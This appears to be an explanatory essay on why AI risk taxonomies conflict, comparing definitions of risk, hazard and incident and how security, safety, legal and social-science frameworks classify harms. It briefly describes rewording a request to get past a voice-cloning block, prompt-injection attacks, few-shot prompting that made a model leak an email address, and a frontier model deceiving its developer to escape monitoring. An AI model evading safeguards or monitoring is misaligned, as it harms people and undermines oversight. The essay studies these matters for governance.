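# Why AI risk taxonomies conflict, and whether a single harmonised taxonomy is achievable

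## What AI risk taxonomies are and how they can disagree

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm into categories. Most have two or three levels, with broad categories divided into narrower ones, and define what belongs in each. Legislators use taxonomies to decide which systems need oversight, companies use them to plan tests, and the people who run incident databases use them to classify reports. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and observed that people in the field use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

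Two taxonomies can differ because their makers chose different words, had different purposes, or disagree about what people should worry about. A remedy for one of these causes does little for the others. Distinguishing them requires some terms from the theory of classification, most of which librarians and statisticians developed for other purposes.

### A small taxonomy and its parts

Suppose a city government wants to keep track of trouble with the AI systems that its residents encounter. Its staff draw up this list:

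- 1 Harm to people
  - 1.1 Bodily injury
  - 1.2 Unfair treatment
  - 1.3 Exposure of private information
- 2 Harm to property
  - 2.1 Loss of money
  - 2.2 Damage to physical objects

An AI system that rejects qualified tenants because of their surnames goes under 1.2, and a delivery robot that dents a parked car goes under 2.2.

The whole list sorts cases by the kind of harm that occurred. Librarians call such a basis for sorting a facet. Hudon's *Facet* gives the example of dividing the class "people" by age into children, adolescents and adults. One could also divide the same people by occupation without changing the age groups. Similarly, the city could add a facet for cause (malfunction, careless use, deliberate misuse) and classify every case by both harm and cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* does this with real reports, sorting the same incidents by cause,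 area of harm and risk level under the European Union's AI Act. An earlier version of the tracker classified 51% of incidents as intentionally caused and 35% as high-risk under the Act. These figures cannot contradict each other, because the first measures intent and the second measures risk level.

Granularity is how fine the categories are. The city has two top-level categories and five below them, and its staff could split "loss of money" further into fraud, lost wages and wrongly refused benefits. Finer categories preserve more information, but each holds fewer cases, and a clerk has more chances to choose the wrong one.

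The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) set two further requirements for a statistical classification. The categories at each level must be mutually exclusive, so that nothing fits more than one and gets counted twice, and exhaustive, so that everything in scope fits at least one and is included in the totals.

The city's list is not exhaustive, because it has no place for a data centre that pollutes a river. The usual fix is a residual category, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". This makes the list formally exhaustive, but the category becomes a nuisance once it fills up. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that this could easily happen with AI. A classification by technique drawn up before the arrival of the transformer, the neural-network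 design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents in "other".

Mutual exclusivity is harder to achieve. Suppose a bank's chatbot shows a customer someone else's account details, and the customer uses them to empty that account. The case fits both 1.3 and 2.1. The city can avoid this by counting harms instead of events, so that the case produces two entries. But if the staff also add a third top-level category, "criminal misuse", the theft alone fits two categories, because the new one comes from a different facet (cause) but sits at the same level as the kinds of harm. Published taxonomies have the same overlap. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the earlier edition of their review, lists "Malicious actors & misuse" beside "Privacy & security", and using AI to infer a stranger's secrets for blackmail could fit both.

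How much this matters depends on how the classification is used. The UN guidelines waive the requirement for classifications used only for analysis, where users may place an item wherever suits their question, but not for those used for official counts.

### Who makes taxonomies, and for what

Among the rules of classification that Hjørland, in *Facet analysis*, takes from the logicians Parry and Hacker is an informal one: a classification should serve the purpose for which its makers built it. Hjørland also recalls John Stuart Mill's complaint about Linnaeus, who grouped plants by their number of stamens and pistils. Mill's objection was that there is seldom anything else to say about all the plants with a given number. A good grouping, on this view, is one where a lot follows from knowing which group a thing is in. For AI risks, what needs to follow varies a great deal with who is doing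 the sorting. The bank chatbot again:

| Who sorts the case | What they have to decide | A category that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Who had a duty, and whether they broke it | Reportable failure in a regulated banking service |
| Incident database | How to file the report so that others can find and count it | Loss of money; exposure of private information |
| Laboratory | Which behaviours to test before release | Model reveals one user's data to another |
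| Auditor | Whether this system has adequate controls | Separation of customer sessions |
| Researcher | How much attention the field gives to a type of risk | Privacy |

None of the entries in the last column is wrong, but hardly any would help the person in the next row. "Privacy" is too broad for an engineer who has to write a test, and "separation of customer sessions" is no use to a researcher comparing chatbots with surveillance cameras.

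Real taxonomies vary in the same way. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes several. The AI Act prohibits some practices outright and attaches duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, to a list of high-risk uses, so its categories identify who must do what. The auditing firm Eticas starts from 10 risks, divides them into 21 areas of assessment, and divides those into 70 scopes for tests. IBM's Risk Atlas groups risks by where they originate: training data, inference (running the trained model), output, agentic behaviour, or a non-technical source. This grouping suits an engineer who is looking for where to intervene.

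Taxonomies used in databases face a constraint that others mostly don't. The UN guidelines require that coders be able to tell categories apart with the information they have. For AI incidents that is often a news story, which may well not reveal whether the fault lay in the training data or in the software around the model. One incident taxonomy, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, deals with this by letting coders mark a technical cause as "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, hosts taxonomies from outside contributors, who remain responsible for them, rather than choosing one. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of these across the full database.

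A taxonomy also depends on the material it is built from. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) built its taxonomy from 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, without consulting earlier taxonomies at that step. The result has 12 categories and 47 subdivisions. The posts described harms that experts working from the literature can easily overlook, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Reddit's users skew young, male and American, so posts from a different group would probably have produced a different taxonomy.

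### Verbal, structural and substantive disagreement

A disagreement is verbal when people agree about the facts and differ only over words. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers uses William James's example of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Bystanders argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains.

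According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database includes near harm in its definition of "incident", while the OECD limits the term to events that lead to harm. If a self-driving car brakes late and misses a child by a few centimetres, that is an incident under the first definition but not the second. Without using the word, both sides can agree that the car nearly hit the child and that the child is unharmed. A glossary can settle this kind of dispute, for instance by reserving one term for harm and another for near misses.

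Verbal disagreement comes in two forms, which Shaw and Gaines separated in *Comparing Conceptual Structures* while working out how to combine several experts' knowledge in one computer system. They call it conflict when experts use the same term for different concepts, and correspondence when experts use different terms for the same concept. Conflict is probably more troublesome, because the shared term hides the difference. Slattery and colleagues found an example in "privacy", which different taxonomies use inconsistently. Shaw and Gaines also warn against forcing "a false consensus" on experts whose concepts differ, and a glossary can do that if its editors treat every difference as one of wording.

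Taxonomies disagree structurally when they divide the same risks by different facets, or more or less finely. For example, a language model might produce ethnic slurs because its training text contained many of them. Taxonomies can classify this problem differently without contradicting each other. IBM's atlas places it under training data or output. An influential taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) summarises, places it under "representation and toxicity", one of six groups based mostly on the kind of harm.

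A crosswalk, which statisticians call a correspondence, is a table that shows which categories in one taxonomy correspond to which in another. A category may match exactly one in the other taxonomy, or several, or none. Crosswalks work well when taxonomies differ in granularity, because several narrow categories add up to a broad one. They work badly when taxonomies use different facets, such as source and type of harm, because training data can be the source of almost any kind of harm and most kinds of harm have several possible sources. Slattery and colleagues had this problem when they tried to merge the classifications in their review. Categories of cause such as "Diffusion of responsibility" did not match narrower ones such as "Noisy Training Data", so they built two taxonomies, one for causes and one for domains of risk. A proposal on the AI Standards Hub website instead links the two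 facets by mapping the main sources of AI risk to specific harms.

Substantive disagreement is a dispute over whether something is a harm at all, or how much it matters. The treatment of AI systems themselves is a clear example. Slattery and colleagues found "AI welfare and rights" in only 3% of the documents they reviewed. That figure alone does not prove a dispute, because someone classifying the risks of medical software may never have thought about the question. But a person who is certain that no machine can suffer will reject the category however carefully it is defined, and a crosswalk would only record "no equivalent". Resolving the dispute would require agreement on values, and here also on some difficult factual questions about minds.

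Even a taxonomy meant to unify others can contain conflicting judgements about how much a risk matters. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) combines the AI Act with two voluntary frameworks for managing AI risk, one from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and one from the US standards agency NIST. The Act sorts systems into tiers largely by what people use them for, whereas a risk assessment examines one system in its setting, so the same system can be high-risk in law but low-risk when measured. The paper treats this mismatch as impossible to remove and keeps both ratings.

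Real disputes are often partly about words and partly about substance. Chalmers allows that words can matter a great deal in law, where the meaning of "murder" decides what happens to people, and the meaning of "incident" now matters in a similar way. Once companies must report incidents, deciding whether near misses count also decides whether companies must spend money reporting them, and people would still disagree about that if they stopped using the word. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can coexist because they describe different aspects of an incident, but that definitions fixing legal obligations "must ultimately be reconciled". Their point about taxonomies is convincing, but the one about definitions is perhaps too strong, since a company can obey two laws with different definitions by doing more paperwork.

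### What "a single taxonomy" could mean

People who want one taxonomy for AI risk may have very different things in mind. At least five are worth separating, here in order of how much each participating body would have to give up:

1. A shared glossary. Everyone uses "hazard" or "incident" in the same sense and keeps their own categories. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI concepts and terminology, is an example for the technical vocabulary.
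2. Shared reporting fields. Every report has the same boxes to fill in, though the answers may still come from different lists. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes fields of this kind, including the name and purpose of the application, the cause and severity of the incident, and any physical harm.
3. Shared top-level categories. Everyone can report in the same few broad classes and subdivides them as they like. This is how the UN guidelines expect countries to handle international classifications: they adopt the upper levels and add national detail below.
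4. A shared full tree. Everyone uses the same categories at every level, with the same definitions. Somebody then has to maintain the tree, decide doubtful cases and issue new versions without ruining comparisons with older data.
5. Shared legal thresholds. The same event triggers the same duty everywhere.

Jurisdictions can share a legal trigger without first agreeing on a taxonomy of risks, as New York and California have done. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident" and dropped an earlier draft's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. California and the EU still use different triggers. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a frontier model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable in California before anyone is harmed, provided that it materially raises the risk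 of catastrophe, while the EU's definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has already occurred.

### Harmonisation and interoperability

All five options are degrees of harmonisation, in which several bodies adopt the same terms, categories or thresholds. Interoperability is a different aim, in which each body keeps its own taxonomy but can still exchange and compare data with the others. Zeng, in *KOS generation, reuse, connection, integration, and mapping*, adds the condition that the data must keep its meaning when exchanged. Making sure that "severe" means the same in two agencies is harder than sending a spreadsheet from one to the other, and some harmonisation, at least of fields and key terms, usually has to come first.

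In practice the two aims often appear together. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* proposes that companies follow each market's binding rules where they apply and use a common layer, independent of any jurisdiction, across markets. In EU law, however, "harmonised standards" is a technical term for standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a law. Golpayegani and colleagues observe that the terms used in the standards now being prepared for the AI Act are not necessarily consistent with the Act itself. Their answer is a machine-readable vocabulary of AI risks that different parties can use to exchange information.

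Interoperability lets each body keep more of its independence, but some detail is lost. Suppose a town next to the invented city records only the two top-level categories, harm to people and harm to property. The city can convert its figures to the town's categories by adding 40 cases of lost money and 10 of damaged objects to get 50 cases of harm to property. But if the town records 50 cases of harm to property, nobody can tell from that figure how many involved lost money and how many involved damaged objects.

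## Risk, hazard, harm and incident

A crosswalk works only if both taxonomies sort the same kind of thing, and many "AI risk taxonomies" do not. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to look for skin cancer in photographs of moles. Four different things could end up on a list of AI risks:

- A hazard: the system learned from photographs that show few people with dark skin.
- A risk: the system might miss a melanoma in a dark-skinned patient, with some probability and some severity.
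- A harm: a patient's cancer spreads because treatment starts late.
- An incident: in March the system cleared a mole that was a melanoma, and the patient started treatment eight months late.

A taxonomy of hazards would have a category for unrepresentative training data, and a taxonomy of harms would have one for damage to health. Neither category contains the other, because unrepresentative data can lead to many kinds of harm, and damage to health can have many causes.

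Published taxonomies often mix these concepts. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that the AI literature often uses "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although they mean different things in the fields they come from. Some taxonomies are consistent, such as Khan and Prithula's *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026), which classifies only harms, in more than 66 types. But Slattery and colleagues' domain taxonomy includes both hazards and harms. Its category for security vulnerabilities describes weaknesses that may never hurt anyone, while its category for increased inequality describes harm to people. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) objects that another of its categories, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", can just as well be a cause,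 and proposes separate taxonomies for harms and sources of risk.

### What "risk" means

In the 2025 version of their review, Slattery and colleagues found that only 8 of 65 documents explicitly defined risk. Six of the eight combined the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. One defined risk as the impact of uncertainty on objectives, and one as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The reviewers used a looser definition, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. This suits a review that has to cover other authors' lists, but they still discarded 87 entries that did not fit the definition. One of these was listed as "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was a risk.

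ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and notes that the effect can be positive. A company therefore faces a risk if its chatbot might sell far more than planned. Risk also depends on whose objectives are considered, usually those of the organisation making the assessment. The organisation can include the safety of strangers among its objectives, but the definition does not require it to.

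US securities law is similar, because it requires companies to disclose the risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Importance to investors is a narrower test than ISO's, so these figures don't measure the effect of ISO 31000, but they suggest how much a list of risks can leave out when "risk" means risk to the company.

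The EU's AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is almost the same wording as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the root of many product safety standards. ISO therefore uses two definitions of risk. According to the OECD's *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, ISO's standards for AI terminology and AI risk management use the other one, which is about objectives. Golpayegani and colleagues consider both standards strong candidates for adoption in support of the AI Act, so a company could have to use one meaning of "risk" for the law and another for the standard.

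### Probability and severity

Even people who agree on probability and severity can disagree about how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, start with the simplest method, which is to multiply the probability *P* of each event *E* by its severity *s* and add up the results:

Expected harm = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

Suppose a translation app has a 0.1 probability of garbling an important contract this year, a harm of severity 10. An AI system that controls a chemical plant has a 0.001 probability of causing a leak, a harm of severity 1,000. The expected harm is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the contract and 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 for the leak. Whether each one gets onto a list of significant risks depends on the rule for inclusion:

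| Rule for inclusion | Garbled contract | Chemical leak |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of at least 0.5 | Included | Included |
| Severity of at least 100 | Left out | Included |
| Probability of at least 0.01 | Included | Left out |

A crosswalk between the lists in the last two rows would find no matches at all, although their makers agree on every number.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that severity comes before probability in the AI Act. The Act bans the police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, because of how severely this interferes with people's rights, regardless of how probable the interference is. Probability is considered later, for example when a company argues that its system poses no significant risk in practice and so should not be classed as high-risk. This reading explains the bans better than expected harm does, since a severe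 but very improbable harm can have a low expected value.

Severity is also hard to express as a number. Courts can award euros for lost property, but damage to freedom of expression has no obvious price. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms instead. Ranks can be used to set a severity threshold, but multiplying them by probabilities is unsound, because "severe" could be twice or a hundred times as bad as "moderate".

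Probability depends on how the event is defined. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. With ten million conversations a day, this happens about ten times a day, and the probability that it happens at least once in a day is close to 1. A company that wants a low rating can choose the per-conversation figure. It can also collect little data and assign zero probability to a harm it has never observed, which Gasiola and colleagues call a form of "risk hacking".

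Averages can also hide differences in risk. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which outcomes average 0.85 and anything below 0.8 is harmful. Making the outcomes more variable without changing their average raises the probability of a harmful one by more than 60%.

Some companies add further factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" to score each hazard from 1 to 64, so easily detected hazards score lower. An older approach by Kaplan and Garrick avoids some of these problems by recording, for each risk, what could happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The contract and the leak then remain separate entries, and readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

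### A dangerous model that nobody can reach

The formula risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability separates the source of danger from the people it could reach and how susceptible they are. Suppose a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is stored on a disconnected computer in a locked room. An assessor scores the hazard at 1,000, the population's vulnerability at 0.5 and exposure at 0, so the risk is 1,000 × 0 × 0.5 = 0. If thieves copy the model and exposure rises to 0.2, the risk becomes 100, although the model has not changed.

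A taxonomy of hazards would include this model from the start, whereas a list of current risks would add it only after the theft. An assessor who combines probability with severity might include it earlier, by estimating the probability that someone will steal it. Some of this disagreement is only about timing, since an assessor can estimate next year's exposure instead of today's. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds a fourth component, response, which covers preventive measures. The locked door might count as a response under this scheme, whereas the three-factor formula treats it as a lack of exposure.

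### The OECD's definitions

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to separate what has happened from what could happen. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which one or more AI systems cause harm, directly or indirectly. The cause can lie in how people developed or used a system, or in a malfunction. Four kinds of harm count:

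- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the event or circumstance only has to be one that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. A serious AI incident is an incident that involves a more severe form of one of these harms, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

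The definitions set no numerical threshold for "serious", and each jurisdiction may decide what counts. The earlier OECD stocktaking explained that the term is vague without numbers, but a threshold in dollars would be arbitrary and would mean different things in different countries.

### Four hard cases

Under the OECD's definitions, a self-driving car's near miss with a child is a hazard, and probably a serious one. The OECD's experts originally had a separate level for near misses but dropped it because they saw no objective way to determine when a hazard had come close to causing an incident. As a result, "hazard" covers both a single event at a particular time and place and a lasting condition such as poor training data. Perset and Aranda also include "AI-related risks" under hazards, although safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk.

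Other sources treat near misses differently. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced a severity scale on which almost killing a small number of people counts as "severe", the same as killing them. CSET's AI Harm Framework, as Golpayegani and colleagues describe it, separates a "harm event", which has happened, from a "harm issue", which could reasonably happen. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of "incident" and reports that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

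A harm spread thinly over millions of people is harder to classify. Suppose a video app's recommendations make each of 20 million users lose two minutes of sleep a night. Each user loses little, but the total is more than 600,000 hours a night. Perset and Aranda chose the words "series of events" partly so that small incidents could add up to a serious one, but they give no method for adding them. It is also unclear whether losing two minutes of sleep harms health. A regulator who applies a severity threshold to each person would find no serious harm, while one who calculates total expected harm might find a great deal.

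The OECD's list covers harm to institutions, but the category can vary. An AI-generated fake announcement that polling stations have closed counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and as harm to communities elsewhere. Damage to a company's reputation counts as harm to property. Technical standards often define harm more narrowly. ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electronics in cars, limits harm to physical injury or damage to people's health, which excludes harm to institutions.

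Finally, a model may have a dangerous capability that nobody has ever used. This is not an incident, because it has caused no harm. The capability could still count as a hazard, because the definition includes the word "circumstance", and Perset and Aranda say that hazards can lie in a system's design, training and operating context. But it qualifies only if it could "plausibly" lead to harm, and people who accept the same definition may disagree about that, depending on whether they trust the developer's safeguards.

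### Using lists of risks to classify incidents

A list of risks should include events that have never happened, since people use it to prevent them, whereas a record of incidents covers only events that have happened and that someone noticed. Sidhu and colleagues identify this mismatch as an open problem.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* applied the same categories to risks in the research literature and to events in the AI Incident Database. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks in the literature but only 4% of the incidents. Malicious use made up 17% of the risks in the literature and over 22% of the incidents, but only 4% of the risks in developers' model documentation. The literature percentages measure how often authors mention a risk, while the incident percentages measure how often journalists report an event. Socioeconomic harm often develops slowly and rarely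 makes the news, so its smaller share of incidents does not show that researchers exaggerate it.

Incident counts alone cannot supply the missing probabilities either, because they do not include the number of times a system was used. Ten failures would be alarming in a system used a hundred times, but much less so in one used ten billion times.

Entries in the two kinds of list also differ in how specific they are. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces". That capability could lead to a romance scam, a fake speech by a politician, or no harm. An incident report concerns a particular use and its victims. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a company describing risks in advance can name only the kind of harm that may occur.

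A list of risks therefore works poorly as a form for reporting incidents. Suppose thieves exploit a flaw in a shop's chatbot, obtain customers' addresses and use them for fraud. The taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues has a category for each stage: security vulnerabilities, loss of privacy, and fraud. But they code each risk under the single most relevant category, so a report of this theft that followed their rule would record only one of the three stages. The form would also have no place for the date, the victims or the amount they lost.

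Risk categories can still be useful as one field among several. Allmendinger and colleagues classified 9,001 incidents by the 24 subdomains of that taxonomy, and the two language models that did the coding agreed closely. But they also had to record who suffered the harm, where it arose, and who provided or deployed the system. For records from the OECD's monitor, which collects hazards as well as incidents, they first had to check whether any harm had occurred.

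It also matters what is recorded about each incident. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, labels each one with a risk level from the AI Act. The level depends mostly on the system's purpose, so a fatal error and a trivial one by the same system could get the same label. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) builds on one taxonomy for risks and another for harms, and links each harm to the people it affected and the problem that led to it.

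## How different disciplines divide AI risks

Specialists tend to classify AI risks by what they can change. Security engineers can block an attack, safety engineers can redesign a part that fails, and judges can order a remedy when a company has violated someone's rights. Their taxonomies therefore start from attacks, failures and rights respectively, and can classify the same event very differently.

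Suppose that, a few days before a European Parliament election, a campaign worker wants a fake recording of a rival candidate admitting to taking bribes. A commercial voice-cloning system blocks the request because it names a politician, so the worker rewords it until the system accepts it. The recording reaches two million people before a social media platform removes it, and the rival narrowly loses.

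### Security and safety engineering

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. They classify each attack by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For generative AI, the top-level categories are:

- availability violations, which stop a system from working properly
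- integrity violations, which make it produce wrong outputs
- privacy compromises, which extract information it should protect
- misuse violations, which get it to do something its owner forbids
- supply chain attacks, which tamper with the data, models or software that developers get from others

An attacker can use one technique for several goals. Prompt injection, which uses text to override a model's instructions, appears in every category except supply chain attacks. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, so their taxonomy doesn't cover a medical chatbot that gives an honest patient the wrong dose.

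The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has a wider scope. Its *Taxonomy Library* describes one view for auditors, which divides problems into security, ethics and performance, and another for developers, which divides them by stage of work: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the database now files all new submissions as "reports" because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

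Safety engineers start with how a system can fail, whether or not anyone attacks it. One established method, Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis, distinguishes four ways a controller can create danger. The controller can fail to act, take an action that is itself dangerous, act at the wrong time, or stop too early or too late. An automatic brake, for example, might not engage, engage on an empty motorway, engage after the collision, or release before the car has stopped. Others derive categories from records of past failures. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* bases its taxonomy on 499 publicly reported incidents.

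### Social science and law

Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, classify harms by whom they affect and how. They distinguish five types:

- representational harms, when a system reflects or reinforces unjust beliefs about a social group
- allocative harms, when it distributes resources or opportunities unfairly
- quality-of-service harms, when it works worse for some people than for others
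- interpersonal harms, when it damages relations between people or communities
- social system harms, when it increases inequality or destabilises society

These categories do not identify what went wrong inside the system. A hiring program that rejects women causes an allocative harm whether its training data were skewed or its owner wanted that result. Shelby and colleagues also accept that the boundaries between the categories are unclear in places and that one system can cause several kinds of harm at once.

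Lawyers look for an infringed right or a breached duty, because without one a court usually has nothing to enforce. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights groups rights under six titles: dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice. The AI Act builds on such rights. Its definition of a "serious incident", as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, even if the breach causes no death or damage.

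### Research on advanced AI

Researchers who worry about very capable AI usually classify the routes by which it could become dangerous. An early example, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), sorts systems into eight categories by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and why. It lists four possible causes: someone made the system dangerous on purpose, someone did so by mistake, something in its environment did so, or the system became dangerous independently. A robot built to kill people would go under "on purpose, before deployment", and a delivery robot that hackers turn into a weapon would go under "on purpose, after deployment".

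This scheme predates today's language models and now matters mostly for its influence on later work. Sidhu and colleagues trace the MIT repository's taxonomy of causes back to it.

Two taxonomies from 2023 also start from causes. *TASRA*, by Critch and Russell, classifies societal-scale harms by whose actions lead to them, whether those people act as a unified group, and whether they intend the harm. Its six types are diffusion of responsibility, AI with a bigger impact than its makers expected, AI with a worse impact than they expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, divides risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks (such as accidents in careless laboratories) and rogue AIs.

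### Where the fake recording goes

| Field | Category for the recording | What people in the field might do |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Misuse violation | Make the block harder to evade |
| Safety engineering | The cloning system acts when it should not; the platform acts too late | Add a check before the system releases a voice; speed up removal |
| Social science | Interpersonal harm to the candidate; social system harm to the election | Find out who believed the fake and how it changed their trust in elections |
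| Law | Citizens' rights (a free election); freedoms (the candidate's personal data) | Order removal or compensation |
| Advanced AI research | Malicious use | Restrict access to convincing voice cloning |

Small changes to the story affect some rows but not others. If the cloning system had had no block, a security taxonomy would probably have no attack to record, although the candidate would suffer just as much. If the platform had caught the recording before anyone heard it, there would still be a misuse violation but no harm to the election.

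Even within one taxonomy, the category can depend on whose conduct is being classified. Under Critch and Russell's scheme, the worker's conduct might count as criminal weaponisation if such fakes did enough damage to society. But if the company knew its block was useless and left it in place to attract customers, the same fakes would also fit wilful indifference. Yampolskiy's matrix fits the case poorly because nobody changed the system, and the worker only found a new way to phrase the request.

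### Causes and consequences

Most of these differences arise because some people sort risks by cause and others by consequence. Sidhu and colleagues make the same distinction among incident taxonomies, some of which explain why an incident happened while others describe the harm it did. Sorting by cause is useful for preventing a repeat, and sorting by consequence is useful for compensating victims or deciding which problems to fund.

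Some taxonomies combine the two. As *The AI Model Risk Catalog* summarises it, the DeepMind taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues has six groups:

- representation and toxicity
- misinformation
- information and safety
- malicious use
- human autonomy and integrity
- socioeconomic and environmental harms

"Malicious use" is a cause, while most of the other categories describe outputs or consequences, so the fake recording fits both "malicious use" and "misinformation". Mixing these kinds of category is understandable in a taxonomy for general use, since readers want to find the topics they have heard of.

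Deliberate discrimination is also hard to place. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. One expert argued that governments already choose AI systems to discriminate against minorities, but conceded that others might file this under a different risk. The consequence is discrimination, but a taxonomy that sorts risks by cause would class it as misuse.

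Categories based on cause can also imply who is to blame. Another expert in the survey compared AI developers to knife makers and said that users should bear more of the responsibility for discriminatory results. People who agree will find "malicious use" a natural heading for many harms, while those who think developers should have built better safeguards might prefer "inadequate safeguards". They can't settle which heading is better by looking at the facts of the case.

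The auditing firm Eticas keeps causes and consequences on separate levels. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) lists personal data leakage as one risk with three mechanisms. A system might reveal data that a user entered, reproduce data that it memorised in training, or mix up data from different customers. A regulator can count all three together, while an engineer can test each one separately. This seems better than placing the mechanisms on the same level as the risk, although someone still has to decide whether to sort first by cause or by consequence.

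### What "privacy", "safety" and "bias" mean

Fields can also use the same heading for different things. In the NIST taxonomy, privacy compromises include model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a company's model by sending it queries. The victim is the company, and the stolen model may contain no personal information. The privacy subdomain of the MIT taxonomy (Slattery et al.) includes "correctly inferring" private facts. If a shop's AI system works out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, it has invaded her privacy without any attack or leak. EU data protection law applies earlier still. A company needs a legal basis to collect personal data at all, so it can break the law even if it keeps the data secure.

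Auditors need a way to measure privacy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use the proportion of trials in which a model reveals personal data. They illustrate the method with published results for an early version of GPT-4 that had someone's email address in its context (the text it was working from). The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when simply asked, 51% after testers showed it one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84% after three examples. Reporting only the 45% average would hide the important finding that the protection worked only against people who made no effort to defeat it.

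Converting these rates into grades requires further judgements. Galdon Clavell and colleagues assign the worst severity level when a model reveals data from its context in 60% of trials, or memorised training data in 30%. They set a lower threshold for training data because people whose data ended up in a training set may have no idea of the exposure, whereas people who type in their own data have some idea. They also allow that a single leak may deserve a high rating in a regulated industry.

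The meaning of "safety" varies at least as much. For an engineer who works on cars, it mainly means that nobody gets hurt. The MIT domain "AI system safety, failures, & limitations" covers AI that pursues its own goals, dangerous capabilities, opaque decisions and the welfare of AI systems. None of the seven MIT domains is specifically about physical injury, so a robot arm crushing a worker's hand would probably go under "lack of capability or robustness" in the safety domain. Companies that run chatbots often use "safety" to mean preventing offensive or dangerous text, much of which the MIT taxonomy places under toxic content. The fake recording is not a safety problem by the car engineer's standard, but a company whose block failed to stop it might well call it one.

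The relationship between safety and security also depends on the field. In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen observe that AI ethics treats security as a way to protect values such as safety and privacy. On that view, a flaw matters because exploiting it could harm people. But a security team can record and fix the flaw without first identifying who it might harm.

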